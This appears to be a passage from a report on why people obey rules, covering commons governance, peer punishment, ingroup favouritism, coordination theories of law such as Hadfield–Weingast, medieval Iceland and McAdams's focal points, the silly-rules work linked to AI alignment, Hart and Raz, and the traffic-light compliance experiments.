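| Design principle | What it means |
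|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits match what the resource can bear, and burdens match benefits |
| Users help make the rules | Most people subject to a rule can take part in changing it |
| Monitoring | The monitors are users themselves or answer to them |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise with repeated or serious offences |
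| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Users can quickly reach a local hearing |
| Freedom to organise | Outside governments let users make their own rules |
| Nested organisation | In large systems, small groups work within bigger ones |

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported, although most of these studies compared existing communities and could not show why they succeeded. Ostrom's cases also involve authority. An official who fines people under a written statute is part of a small village government, and the seventh principle depends on a larger government not interfering. The cases still count against Hobbes, but more narrowly, because the villagers created the power over themselves instead of submitting to an existing one.

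### Covenants without the sword

Ostrom borrowed a phrase from Hobbes for the title of *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), which she wrote with the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner. In their laboratory game, eight students drew on a shared resource, and the more they took, the less it yielded for everyone. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gain that the groups achieved.

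| What the players could do | Share of possible gain | After fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Talk once and adopt their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking alone helped much more than fines alone, contrary to what Hobbes would have expected. Players who could fine but not talk had no agreed standard to enforce, and spent most of what they gained on punishing each other. Players who had chosen their own fines rarely needed to use them. The groups that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the last row probably slightly overstates how much the fines helped.

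The students also had selfish reasons to behave. Fehr and Gächter point out that the same people played together for an unknown number of rounds and could learn who had taken too much. Repeated dealings and reputation could therefore explain part of the result, as they could in Törbel. Fehr and Gächter designed their own experiments to exclude both.

### Why people favour their own group

People also obey a group's rules because they want to stay in the group. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided schoolboys in Bristol into two groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The boys never learned who else was in their group and could not give themselves money, but they gave more to members of their own group than to members of the other. Tajfel's followers concluded that people get part of their sense of identity from their group, and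 that even a trivial label therefore creates some loyalty.

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi offered a more practical explanation. In his view, people help fellow group members because they expect help in turn from anyone in the group, a form of indirect reciprocity limited to members. A person who is stingy with fellow members, unlike one who is stingy only with outsiders, risks losing a place in this network.

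If loyalty comes from identity, people should favour a fellow member even when that member doesn't know they share a group. If Yamagishi is right, they shouldn't, because they can't expect favours in return from someone who doesn't recognise them as a fellow member. Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune tested this in 2008 with a game in which one player divides money with another. Players gave more to members of their own group only when both sides knew that they shared it. In an earlier experiment by David Karp, Yamagishi and others, favouritism disappeared when participants received a fixed payment and so did not depend on what other members gave them.

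Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014). On average, people cooperated more with their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. If we picked one person dealing with a fellow member and one dealing with an outsider, the first would be the more cooperative about 59 per cent of the time. The gap was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each side's earnings depend on the other, and 0.19 where one person just gave money away. It was also larger when both sides knew they belonged to the same group. These patterns favour Yamagishi. The smaller gap of 0.19 leaves some room for loyalty without any expected return, or for a habit of expecting one. (Whether the preference of LLMs for text written by LLMs resembles any of this is a separate question.)

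Balliet and his colleagues also found that the gap came from generosity towards insiders, not hostility to outsiders. Someone may therefore strictly follow a norm of fair dealing within a group and treat everyone else with the indifference of a selfish person.

### The fear of exclusion

Losing one's place in a group can be a harsher penalty than a fine. According to Hywel Francis, whom Fehr and Gächter quote, strikers' communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs during the British miners' strike of 1984, and made them sing on their own at chapel. The communities were punishing them, without any court order, for breaking a rule that the government wanted them to break.

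In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005), Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let players vote to remove members of their group, and contributions rose to nearly 100 per cent of what players had. Expulsion largely avoids the problem of second-order free riding, because voting takes little effort. Unlike withholding contributions, it penalizes only the free rider.

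The fear of exclusion does not seem to depend on careful calculation. The psychologist Kipling Williams devised an online game of catch in which the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant. Within minutes, people who are left out report lower self-esteem and a weaker sense of belonging. Lisa Zadro, Williams and Rick Richardson found in 2004 that this happened even when participants knew a computer controlled the other players. People who react so strongly to a meaningless exclusion may well follow a group's rules without working out how likely the group is to exclude them.

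### Players who punish the generous

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) found that people can also punish peers who cooperate. They ran the public goods game with university students in 16 cities, including Boston, Copenhagen and Riyadh. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* explains that the researchers chose students from middle- and upper-class families in each city to make the groups comparable. Players in all the cities punished free riders. In some cities, especially Muscat and Athens, they also often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had.

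Where players often punished cooperators, allowing punishment did little to increase cooperation. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18.0 tokens out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Players punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of dodging taxes or fares.

Revenge partly explains why some free riders fine high contributors. A free rider who has paid a fine may guess that a high contributor imposed it, and retaliate. When Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let players retaliate against whoever had fined them, people became less willing to punish and contributions fell. Some players may also dislike anyone whose generosity makes them look stingy.

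Supporters of strong reciprocity, including Gächter, who co-authored the study, can partly accommodate these findings. If punishment can enforce anything, it need not always enforce cooperation. But they can no longer treat the Zurich results as typical. Peer sanctions helped most where people already shared a norm of contributing and accepted that free riders deserved a fine, both of which Ostrom's villagers had spent generations establishing.

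### Giving money to computers

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West raised a more basic doubt about whether players understand these games. In *Prosocial Preferences Do Not Explain Human Cooperation in Public-Goods Games* (2013), they had some participants put money into a "black box" that followed the rules of a public goods game, without telling them that other people were involved. These participants contributed about as much as those who knew they were playing with others.

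Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers, which have no welfare to care about. The players divided into the same types seen in games between people. Some matched the computers' contributions, as conditional cooperators do, and others gave nothing. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to contribute more. The usual test questions at the start of an experiment did not ensure that players understood the game.

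If most contributions are mistakes, then they decline over the rounds because people learn the rules, not because disappointed cooperators give up, as is usually thought. But an earlier study by Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban (2002), which also compared games with people and games with computers, attributed only about half of all cooperation to confusion. People who give to a computer also aren't necessarily confused. Those who felt hurt when a computer left them out of a game of catch knew it was a computer, and habits formed among people may carry over to machines in the same way.

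Confusion is a weaker explanation for punishment. A player who pays 1 unit to take 3 from a named low contributor has seen what that person did and chosen a target. Misunderstanding the payoffs of a group project is unlikely to lead to that choice, although a player could still wrongly expect to profit from it later. Confusion also can't explain why people returned wallets or why some Bavarians paid their church tax, since they didn't need a formula to know that keeping the money would leave them richer.

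### Punishment outside the laboratory

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people punish in experiments but asked whether they do so elsewhere. He argued that the experiments show how people respond when they can fine strangers, but not that costly punishment by individuals is what holds real communities together. In the anthropological literature on small stateless societies, he found a great deal of gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which required little sacrifice from the punishers. More serious action usually came from people acting together or from someone with recognised authority.

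Polly Wiessner's research among the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari, gives the best picture of such a society. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (2005) analysed 308 conversations from the 1970s and 1990s. People constantly corrected one another by joking about stingy hunters, mocking boastful ones, and complaining about troublemakers loudly enough for them to hear. They seldom fought. Critics usually spoke when others agreed with them, which spread the blame for the criticism, and they took care not to drive away relatives or useful members of the camp.

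These conversations support both sides. They show ordinary people enforcing norms all the time without police or courts, as the theory of strong reciprocity requires. But the enforcers had found ways to do this without losing much themselves, as Guala would expect. They also had to go on living with the people they corrected, so they could have benefited from their criticism.

Sarah Mathew and Boyd found a tougher case among the Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya. For *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011), they reconstructed 88 cattle raids. Raiding parties typically had several hundred men, most of them neither relatives nor regular companions. A warrior could easily die, yet men who stayed home or hung back also benefited from the safety that raiding brought the Turkana. Some men deserted or acted as cowards. If the community agreed that a man had done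 wrong, his age-mates might tie him to a tree and beat him, or make him give up an animal.

The Turkana have no central government, yet they punish offenders on a scale that neither kinship nor repeated dealings between pairs can easily explain. This shows that people impose serious sanctions on their peers outside laboratories too. The process differs considerably from the experiments, in which individuals decide alone and anonymously whether to fine strangers. Among the Turkana, the community discusses the offence first, and many people carry out the punishment, so no single punisher takes on much risk.

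Boyd, Gintis and Bowles had already revised their theory along these lines in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010). In their new model, members first signal that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others signal too. The more members join in, the less each one loses by punishing. A lone punisher among defectors is no longer ruined, because he does nothing without support. This removes the obstacle that had kept punishers from spreading when they were rare. The revision also brings the theory closer to Guala's reading of the evidence.

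Punishers who wait for one another need to agree on what counts as an offence. The Turkana settle this by talking, and the villagers of Törbel wrote it down. Law may help larger groups agree on whom to punish. In *Environmental Policies Can Buttress Conservation Norms*, Nolan (2016) found that people disapproved more of non-cooperators when a formal system of sanctions was in place.

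## The view that law works by coordinating the community

The Turkana talk over each offence before deciding whether to punish it, but merchants in different cities and strangers on a road can't. Some legal scholars and economists think law exists largely to solve this problem. In their view, people learn from a law what everyone else will treat as wrong, and this can change their behaviour even if no official ever punishes anyone.

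### Two buyers and a seller

Hadfield and Weingast, a legal scholar and a political scientist, turned this idea into a formal model in 2012. In the model, two buyers repeatedly deal with the same seller and pay in advance. Neither buyer cares what happens to the other, and no court or police force can act against the seller.

Suppose each buyer pays 10 for goods worth 16 to them, and proper delivery costs the seller 6, so the seller earns 4 on an honest sale. Occasionally the seller has a chance to cheat one buyer by sending something worthless, which saves the 6. The buyers can respond only by refusing to buy in the next round. A payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now.

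| Who boycotts the seller | Seller's gain from cheating | Seller's loss in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 0 |
| The cheated buyer alone | 6 | 3.6 |
| Both buyers | 6 | 7.2 |

Only a joint boycott makes honesty pay. (A lone buyer could do more damage by staying away for longer, but the model limits each boycott to one round.)

But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A delivery that comes two days late may be worthless to a factory that keeps no spare stock, while another customer would hardly notice the delay. If each buyer boycotts by its own standards, the seller can't tell what to avoid and the other buyer can't tell when to join in. They need an institution that publicly classifies deliveries as wrongful or acceptable, but it doesn't need the power to punish. It could be a council of village elders, a merchants' guild or a supreme court.

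Each buyer must also find boycotting worthwhile. Suppose the seller has a chance to cheat each buyer in one sale out of five. A buyer who puts up with this still earns 0.8 × 16 − 10 = 2.8 a round on average, and loses that much by staying away for a round. If the seller never cheated, the buyer would earn 6 a round, which is 3.2 more. With future rounds weighted at 0.9, 0.81 and so on, ending the cheating is worth 9 × 3.2 = 28.8 in total. If the institution condemns only a share r of the acts that this buyer considers cheating, the improvement is worth 28.8r. A buyer who is sure the other buyer will join therefore gains by boycotting if r is more than about one tenth, and a buyer who is less sure needs a higher r.

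A selfish buyer will join the boycott even when the other buyer was the victim, because continuing to buy from a condemned seller would show that they no longer think the institution is worth supporting. The other buyer would then have no reason to boycott in future, the seller would realise this, and both buyers would lose their protection. Each buyer therefore gives up 2.8 now to preserve the expectation of future boycotts, which keeps the seller honest.

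### What the classification has to be like

The classification must have certain features if buyers are to rely on it and on each other.

| Feature | Why the boycott depends on it |
|---|---|
| Public | The seller can avoid a wrong, and the buyers can respond to it together, only if all three know what counts as one |
| Clear, with one final authority | If the buyers reach different verdicts, only one of them boycotts |
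| General | Nobody can list every future deal, so people need principles that they can apply to new cases |
| Stable and applied as announced | A buyer gives up profit today for protection later, which is worth little if the rules may change |
| Relevant to every necessary punisher | A buyer whose own complaints never count gains nothing by joining |
| Impartial | People can predict a ruling only if it doesn't depend on who makes it |
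| Open to argument | Only the buyer knows about an unusual need, so the buyer must be able to explain it |

Legal philosophers such as Lon Fuller had already named many of these features as marks of law or of the rule of law, usually defending them as fair to the people the law governs or as necessary for people to follow it. Hadfield and Weingast instead derive them from the need to recruit volunteers to carry out punishment. They prove only that a boycott can last when the classification is clear and serves both buyers well enough. Their claims about impartiality and open argument are conjectures. Their approach implies that a ruler with enough police needs none of these features. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that any order we would want to call legal has to rely at least partly on ordinary people for enforcement.

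### Law without police in Iceland

Medieval Iceland came close to the situation in the model. From about 930 until the 1260s it had laws and courts but no king, army or police. Each summer chieftains and farmers met at an assembly called the Althing. An elected official, the lawspeaker, recited a third of the laws there from memory, so people heard all of them over three years. Anyone could ask him what the law was.

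Someone with a grievance brought a case before judges whom the chieftains had chosen from among the farmers. The most serious sentence was full outlawry. An outlaw lost his property, nobody could legally feed him, shelter him or carry him abroad, and anyone could kill him without owing compensation to his family. People who helped him risked being outlawed themselves. But carrying out the sentence was up to the person who won the case, along with his relatives and allies.

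The Icelanders took great care to have only one version of the law. They began writing it down in the winter of 1117–18, and soon had several manuscripts that did not always match. Their law code therefore set rules for which copy prevailed. The bishops' books outranked all others. If those differed, the one that treated the point at greater length prevailed, and if they were equally long, the copy at the bishopric of Skálholt did. People who depend on volunteers to enforce a judgment have good reason to settle such details in advance.

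The system worked imperfectly. According to his saga, the outlaw Grettir survived for nearly twenty years, partly because friends took him in. A poor farmer with a good case needed a strong ally to enforce it. By the thirteenth century a few families controlled most of the chieftaincies and fought one another with private armies, and in 1262–64 the Icelanders accepted the rule of the Norwegian king. Still, the legal system lasted three centuries without police. Kinship, feuds and fear of powerful neighbours also restrained Icelanders, so we can't credit the law alone.

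### The sign at the junction

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) applies coordination to people deciding whether to obey, rather than whether to punish. He starts with the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people in New Haven where and when they would meet someone in New York without having arranged a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. These answers are focal points, which are options that stand out so clearly that people expect each other to choose them.

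Two drivers who reach a junction at the same moment have a similar problem, except that their interests partly conflict. Each wants to go first, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. McAdams uses the following payoffs for this kind of game, known as Hawk-Dove or Chicken, with the row player's number first.

| | Other waits | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **I wait** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **I go** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

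The game has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits, but the drivers can't work out from the payoffs which of them should wait. If both choose at random, in equilibrium each goes one time in three, so they crash one time in nine and average 0.67 each. Now suppose someone puts up a give-way sign on the side road. A driver on the side road expects the other car to keep going, so waiting earns 0 and going earns −2. The driver therefore obeys the sign even without fearing a fine or respecting the authority that put it up. People who spend half their time on each kind of road now average 1.

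Experiments support the basic mechanism. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) had people play a Hawk-Dove game after receiving a message that highlighted one of the two equilibria. The players tended to reach that equilibrium, even when they could see that a mechanical device had picked the message at random. A message from another participant had a significantly stronger effect than one from the device only if the experimenters had chosen that participant on merit.

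If an arbitrary message can coordinate people, law needs some advantage over the other messages they receive. McAdams suggests that people are more likely to have heard of a law, and to know that others have heard of it, and that an official rule stands out among competing recommendations. He doesn't claim that this matters more than penalties. Coordination also can't explain obedience in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does. For example, a sign telling passengers to pay their fare gives a selfish passenger no reason to pay. Hadfield and Weingast can explain obedience in such cases, because in their model other people punish the passenger who doesn't pay.

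In a review of McAdams's later book on the subject, the legal scholar Gulati objects that stop and give-way signs are much the same around the world but work far better in some places than in others. In his hometown in India, he reports, most drivers don't seem to understand a stop sign. This partly fits the theory, since a sign coordinates drivers only if they expect each other to follow it. But something other than the sign must have created that expectation in one town and not in another.

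### Why trivial rules may help

A newcomer to a group can read its rules without learning whether anyone enforces them. Finding out by lending money or leaving a door unlocked may be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that people can learn this more safely by watching what happens to those who break "silly" rules. They call a rule silly if breaking it has no direct effect on anyone else's welfare, however much the rule means to the people who follow it.

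Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they smoke over a fire and fit only with dark feathers. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. An outsider who saw how they treated him would learn that the Awá notice and react when someone breaks a rule.

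In the model, some members of a group always punish violations they witness, and the rest never do. When an important rule applies to an interaction, a member gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. When a silly rule applies, nobody gains or loses directly, but everyone involved sees whether the bystander was willing to punish.

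Suppose a member's evidence amounts to 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, which gives an estimate of 60 per cent. If the next bystander fails to punish, the estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent, and the member may leave for good after one bad experience. If nine out of ten dealings involve silly rules, the member sees about nine bystanders for every dealing that has something at stake, so one failure to punish matters much less.

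Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members under three conditions.

| Condition | Effect of having many silly rules |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent punish, and members are confident of this | Groups are more likely to shrink or collapse, because enforcement takes effort and teaches members little |
| 60 per cent punish, but members have lost confidence | Groups are more likely to survive |
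| Only 40 per cent punish, and members are unsure | Groups collapse faster |

In the second condition, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90 per cent of dealings involved silly rules survived, with an average of 50 members remaining. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. The faster collapse in the third condition is also an advantage, because members do better to leave a group that no longer enforces its important rules. Both benefits depend on silly rules taking very little effort to enforce.

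The argument also assumes that people who enforce trivial rules will enforce important ones. This is true in the model because punishers there, by definition, punish every violation. But in a town where people police each other's clothes and ignore theft, a newcomer who saw them enforce the dress code would wrongly expect them to punish theft too.

### Poisonous berries

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that trivial rules may also benefit people by giving them practice at following and enforcing rules. The researchers trained small neural networks from scratch by trial and error. These agents had no language and began by moving at random, so they were very different from LLM agents.

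Eight agents at a time moved around a simple two-dimensional world and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One kind of berry was poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating one, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard for the agent to work out which berry had done the harm.

Agents could also fire a beam that took 35 points from another agent and normally took 20 from the one firing it. The researchers compared a world without rules with one where only the poisonous berry was taboo and one where a harmless berry was taboo as well. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the others saw it change colour, and whoever punished it with the beam earned 15 points instead of losing 20.

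The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when it was taboo, because punishment came much sooner than the effects of the poison. Groups with this taboo eventually earned more than groups without rules, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Adding the pointless taboo raised earnings further in the middle stages of training. It led to more violations early on, which gave the agents more practice at punishing. Once they punished reliably, they learned more quickly to avoid the poisonous berry.

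The experiment explains how learners might benefit from a useless rule, but it doesn't explain why anyone enforces rules, because the researchers rewarded the agents for punishing violators. They also chose the taboos themselves. Researchers have since used arbitrary rules to study language models. *Reading the Room* (October 2026) describes a set of 48 "silly norms", which models have to infer from how a community reacts, because the norms are unlikely to have appeared in their training data.

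### Expensive boycotts, unjust laws and rival laws

The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model lose little by joining a boycott, but people often have much more to lose. Suppose the only doctor in a valley charges 10 for a visit worth 50 to the patient, and gets a chance to cheat a given patient once in 50 visits. A patient who stays away for a round gives up 0.98 × 50 − 10 = 39 on average. Ending the cheating would be worth 1 a round, or 9 in total, so the boycott would not be worthwhile however good the classification was.

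Hadfield and Weingast avoid second-order free riding, where buyers leave the punishing to others, by using a model with two buyers in which a boycott needs both. The problem returns with more buyers. A boycott by 60 customers out of 100 may be enough to deter the seller, so each customer can leave it to the others. Hadfield and Weingast think that in larger groups a refusal to punish would still damage confidence, but they accept that free riding may be a key reason why states took over enforcement.

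The theory also does not guarantee that the law will be just. A classification has to serve only the people whose help is needed for punishment. If two nobles can deter a seller by themselves, the law can ignore a peasant he cheats. A focal point can be just as unfair. Suppose a law required members of one caste always to give way at junctions. They would get 0 every time, less than the 0.67 they would average with no rule, yet none of them could gain by defying the law alone. Coordination, like peer punishment, can keep harmful customs in place.

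A community may also divide over whose classification to follow. This nearly happened in Iceland in 999 or 1000, when Christians and pagans at the Althing each declared that they would no longer share a law with the other. According to Ari Thorgilsson's *Book of the Icelanders*, written in the early twelfth century, they left the decision to the lawspeaker Thorgeir, a pagan. He lay under his cloak for a day and a night, then warned that if they divided the law they would also divide the peace. He ruled that everyone should accept baptism, but that people could still eat horsemeat, abandon unwanted infants and sacrifice in secret. Both sides accepted the ruling. The story fits the theory well, since Thorgeir had no troops and many of those who obeyed him disliked his choice. But the outcome also depended heavily on both sides trusting the same man, and the model doesn't explain where such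 trust comes from.

Even where the theory fits, it may explain too much. Posner, in *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, remarks that game theory is better at showing that cooperation is consistent with rationality than at showing that rationality requires it. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, universal cheating with no boycotts is also an equilibrium. The model shows that law without police is possible, but historians still have to establish where such law was the main reason people behaved well.

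### How it differs from reputation and from respect for rules

Theories of reputation are mostly about how news of cheating reaches people who did not see it. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, both buyers see everything the seller does, but they still can't act together until they know which acts both will treat as wrong. The model of the law merchant assumes that traders already agree on which acts are wrong, so its judge mainly has to keep records. If two honest merchants disagree about whether a late delivery is a breach of contract, spreading the news will make more people aware of the dispute but won't settle it.

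The coordination account also does not assume that people are attached to rules. Hadfield and Weingast criticise theories that explain legal order by a taste for obeying the law, because those theories don't explain where the taste comes from. The buyers in their model obey the classification only while they can use it to predict what others will do. Likewise, a driver who follows McAdams's reasoning waits at a junction because another car may be coming. That driver has no reason to stop at a red light on an empty road with a clear view and nobody watching.

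## The view that people respect rules as rules

Some drivers stop at a red light on an empty road at night. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that theories built on incentives and predictions miss what the light means to such a driver. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined an observer who watches traffic without knowing its rules. The observer would notice that cars usually stop at red, and might treat the light as a sign that they will stop, as dark clouds are a sign of rain. Most drivers themselves see the light as a reason to stop, and criticise people who drive through it. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view.

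Hart also distinguished having an obligation from being forced. Someone robbed at gunpoint is forced to hand over their wallet but has no obligation to do so. He thought a legal system could survive even if only its officials took the internal point of view, although in a healthy one most citizens would too.

Hart's student Joseph Raz described how a rule might enter a person's reasoning. Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator where their fence should go. Each has reasons for preferring a particular line, such as a favourite tree. Once the arbitrator has ruled, they are supposed to stop acting on those reasons, because arbitration would be pointless if each still followed their own judgement. Raz called the ruling an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. (He denied that people have a general duty to obey the law, so this is an account of how people treat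 an authority they accept.)

Economists usually treat respect for rules as one more thing to weigh. In Becker's formula, a person would then break a rule when

gain from breaking it > p × F + m

where m is how much the person dislikes breaking rules. A large enough gain always outweighs m. For someone who follows a rule in Raz's way, the gain doesn't count, at least while the authority stays within its proper limits.

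In Bicchieri's account, obedience is less absolute because it depends on what people expect others to do and approve of. A driver may stop on an empty road without thinking about fines, but start driving through after a few weeks in a town where nobody else stops.

### Whether a rule stops people weighing

If Raz is right, people who accept a rule shouldn't look for information that would matter only if they were still deciding for themselves. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) tested this online in *Norms as obligations* with 784 Americans, who each chose between two options. Option A always paid the chooser slightly more, but its effect on a second person depended on which of two equally likely versions of the game the chooser was in.

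| | Chooser gets | Other person gets, version 1 | Other person gets, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Option B | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Before choosing A or B, choosers could find out which version they were in, for free or for one cent. Some saw a request to choose A, some saw a request to choose B, and the rest saw neither. The requests included a reminder that people could ignore them, and did not mention finding out the version.

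When there was no request, 32 per cent of choosers looked, compared with 25 per cent when there was one, whichever option it named. Many people also complied with the request. Among those who didn't look, 86 per cent chose A when there was no request, but only 35 per cent did when the request was to choose B. About 30 people who were asked to choose B looked and found that it would leave both players worse off. Roughly a fifth of them chose it anyway, compared with about 3 per cent of people in the same position without a request.

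Hoeft and colleagues argue that people weighing everything up would have looked more when the request was to choose B, because they had more to lose by obeying blindly. That is a fair point, but a fall of seven percentage points is modest, and most people didn't look under either request. Someone with a very high m would also have no reason to look, since the information wouldn't change their choice. The experiment fits Raz's account but doesn't rule out the economists' account.

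### Waiting alone at a red light

The traffic-light task described at the start of the report measures obedience more directly. Gächter and colleagues used it in four sets of experiments with 14,034 people, most of them Americans working on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants typically earned 85 cents if they jumped the light and 35 cents if they waited, so those who obeyed gave up 50 cents.

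When people were alone and unwatched, 70 per cent waited for green. Among those who first had to answer questions about how much each choice would earn them, 58 per cent waited. Inattention probably explains some of this difference, but it also suggests that many people follow a rule by default and start calculating only when something draws their attention to the money. In a more abstract version, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60 per cent complied.

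These figures reflect both respect for the rule and social expectations, which people can have even when alone. In a separate group of spectators, nearly 80 per cent thought most people would call waiting "very socially appropriate", and the group's median guess was that 60 per cent of participants would wait. To separate the two motives, Gächter and colleagues asked other participants what they would do if 0 to 20 per cent of people followed the rule, if 21 to 40 per cent did, and so on up to 100. A further group answered similar questions about how many people disapproved of breaking it. One of the five cases was true and determined what participants earned.

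| Response across the five cases | Others follow the rule | Others disapprove of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 20% | 19% |
| Never wait | 34% | 29% |
| Wait once enough others do or disapprove | 31% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 15% | 22% |

When a later repetition is included, 22 or 23 per cent of participants always waited. Gächter and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on respect for the rule, because people who respond to others may respect it too. The figure could also be too high, because different people answered the two sets of questions, and someone who ignored what others did might still have cared what they thought. Anyone who gave the same answer five times without reading would also count as an unconditional follower.

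The answers also allow a rough estimate of what might happen if people could watch one another for longer. In the combined results, 36 per cent said they would wait if hardly anyone else did, and 60 per cent if almost everyone did. Assuming the share rises in a straight line between those figures, about 51 per cent would wait if they expected 60 per cent to. If they then expected 51 per cent to wait, about 48 per cent would, and with further repetition the share would settle at roughly 47 per cent. The estimate shows how unconditional followers can keep obedience from collapsing even when most other people copy what they see.

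### Watching others break the rule

In another experiment, participants did the task three times. In the second round, some saw circles on the screen that reproduced the moves of one to six earlier participants. Those who saw no peers became more obedient than they had been in the first round, and 77 per cent of them waited.

In groups of two or more peers, a single violator lowered the rate by about eight percentage points. When all six peers jumped the light, 55 per cent of participants still waited. The share of peers who broke the rule mattered more than their number, and peers who all waited made little difference. People who had seen violations were also more likely to jump the light in the third round, when they were alone again. (A later section asks whether rule-breaking spreads among AI agents in a similar way.)

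In *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation*, Engel (2021) varied how much money people gave up by obeying a rule. The 178 participants, most of them students, could earn money by moving up to 48 sliders on a screen, but an unenforced rule required them to stop at a certain number. When they knew that all five other members of their group were obeying, 66 per cent obeyed a limit of 41 sliders and 44 per cent obeyed a limit of 5. If they had treated the rule as a strict exclusionary reason, they would have obeyed it however much they had to give up. They evidently weighed the sacrifice, although making it six times larger reduced obedience by only a third.

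Each additional violator in the group made a participant about two percentage points more likely to break the rule. But even when all five others broke it, participants did so about as often as when they had decided alone, though those who broke it went further over the limit. In this experiment, obedient peers improved behaviour and disobedient ones did little harm, roughly the opposite of what happened at the traffic light. The difference may come from what people expected of others. More than half of Engel's participants broke the rule when alone, so they may have expected others to break it too and been surprised by those who obeyed, whereas people at the traffic light would have been surprised by violators.

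The effect of seeing others break a rule also depends on the rule. Engel asked 221 people what they would do in everyday situations where they were unlikely to be caught. Their willingness to keep to the speed limit in a village fell by 11 percentage points if they saw one other car speeding, and by another 8 if they saw many. Almost nobody said they would leave litter in a national park, even if other visitors had. These are only stated intentions, and people may be more reluctant to admit to littering than to speeding.

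### Adding harm and punishment

Gächter and colleagues then added the other motives one at a time. First they promised the Red Cross a dollar, which it would lose if the participant jumped the light. Next they added a 10 per cent chance that a violator would lose all the money from the task, and finally they raised that to 90 per cent. The last column comes from separate participants, who answered questions about what others did or thought.

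| What happens if a participant jumps the light | Waited for green | Would wait in all five cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 27% |
| The Red Cross loses a dollar | 61% | 39% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

With a 10 per cent chance of punishment, jumping the light earned 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for waiting. With a 90 per cent chance, it earned only 8.5 cents. A selfish participant indifferent to risk would jump the light in the first three conditions and wait in the last. More than half of the participants waited when jumping earned more on average, and more than a fifth jumped when waiting earned more. Some of those who jumped in the last condition may have been gambling, but about 6 per cent of the people asked about that condition said they would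 jump whatever others did or thought, perhaps out of defiance.

Gächter and colleagues conclude that respect for rules and social expectations account for most of the obedience, because 55 per cent of people waited before the researchers added any other motive. This holds for their task, but the comparison depends on how strong they made each motive. If the rule protected someone's life or carried a prison sentence, respect for rules would explain a smaller share of the obedience.

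### Whether rule-followers are better partners

*Rules, Rule-Following, and Cooperation* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2012), which introduced the original traffic-light task, tested whether people's tendency to wait at an imaginary light is connected with how they treat each other. Participants guided a stick figure past five red lights and gave up about €2 of a possible €6 if they waited at all of them. Without telling anyone, the researchers then divided each set of eight people into the four who had waited longest and the four who had waited least. Each group of four played a public goods game for ten rounds.

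| Average contribution, as a share of what players had | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of rule-followers | 57% | 64% |
| Groups of rule-breakers | 58% | 29% |
| Unsorted groups | – | 42% |

Groups of rule-followers and groups of rule-breakers started out equally generous, but only the rule-followers stayed generous. In groups that the researchers had not sorted, rule-followers contributed no more than rule-breakers, probably because rule-followers tend to be conditional cooperators, who sustain each other's contributions but cut their own when grouped with free riders.

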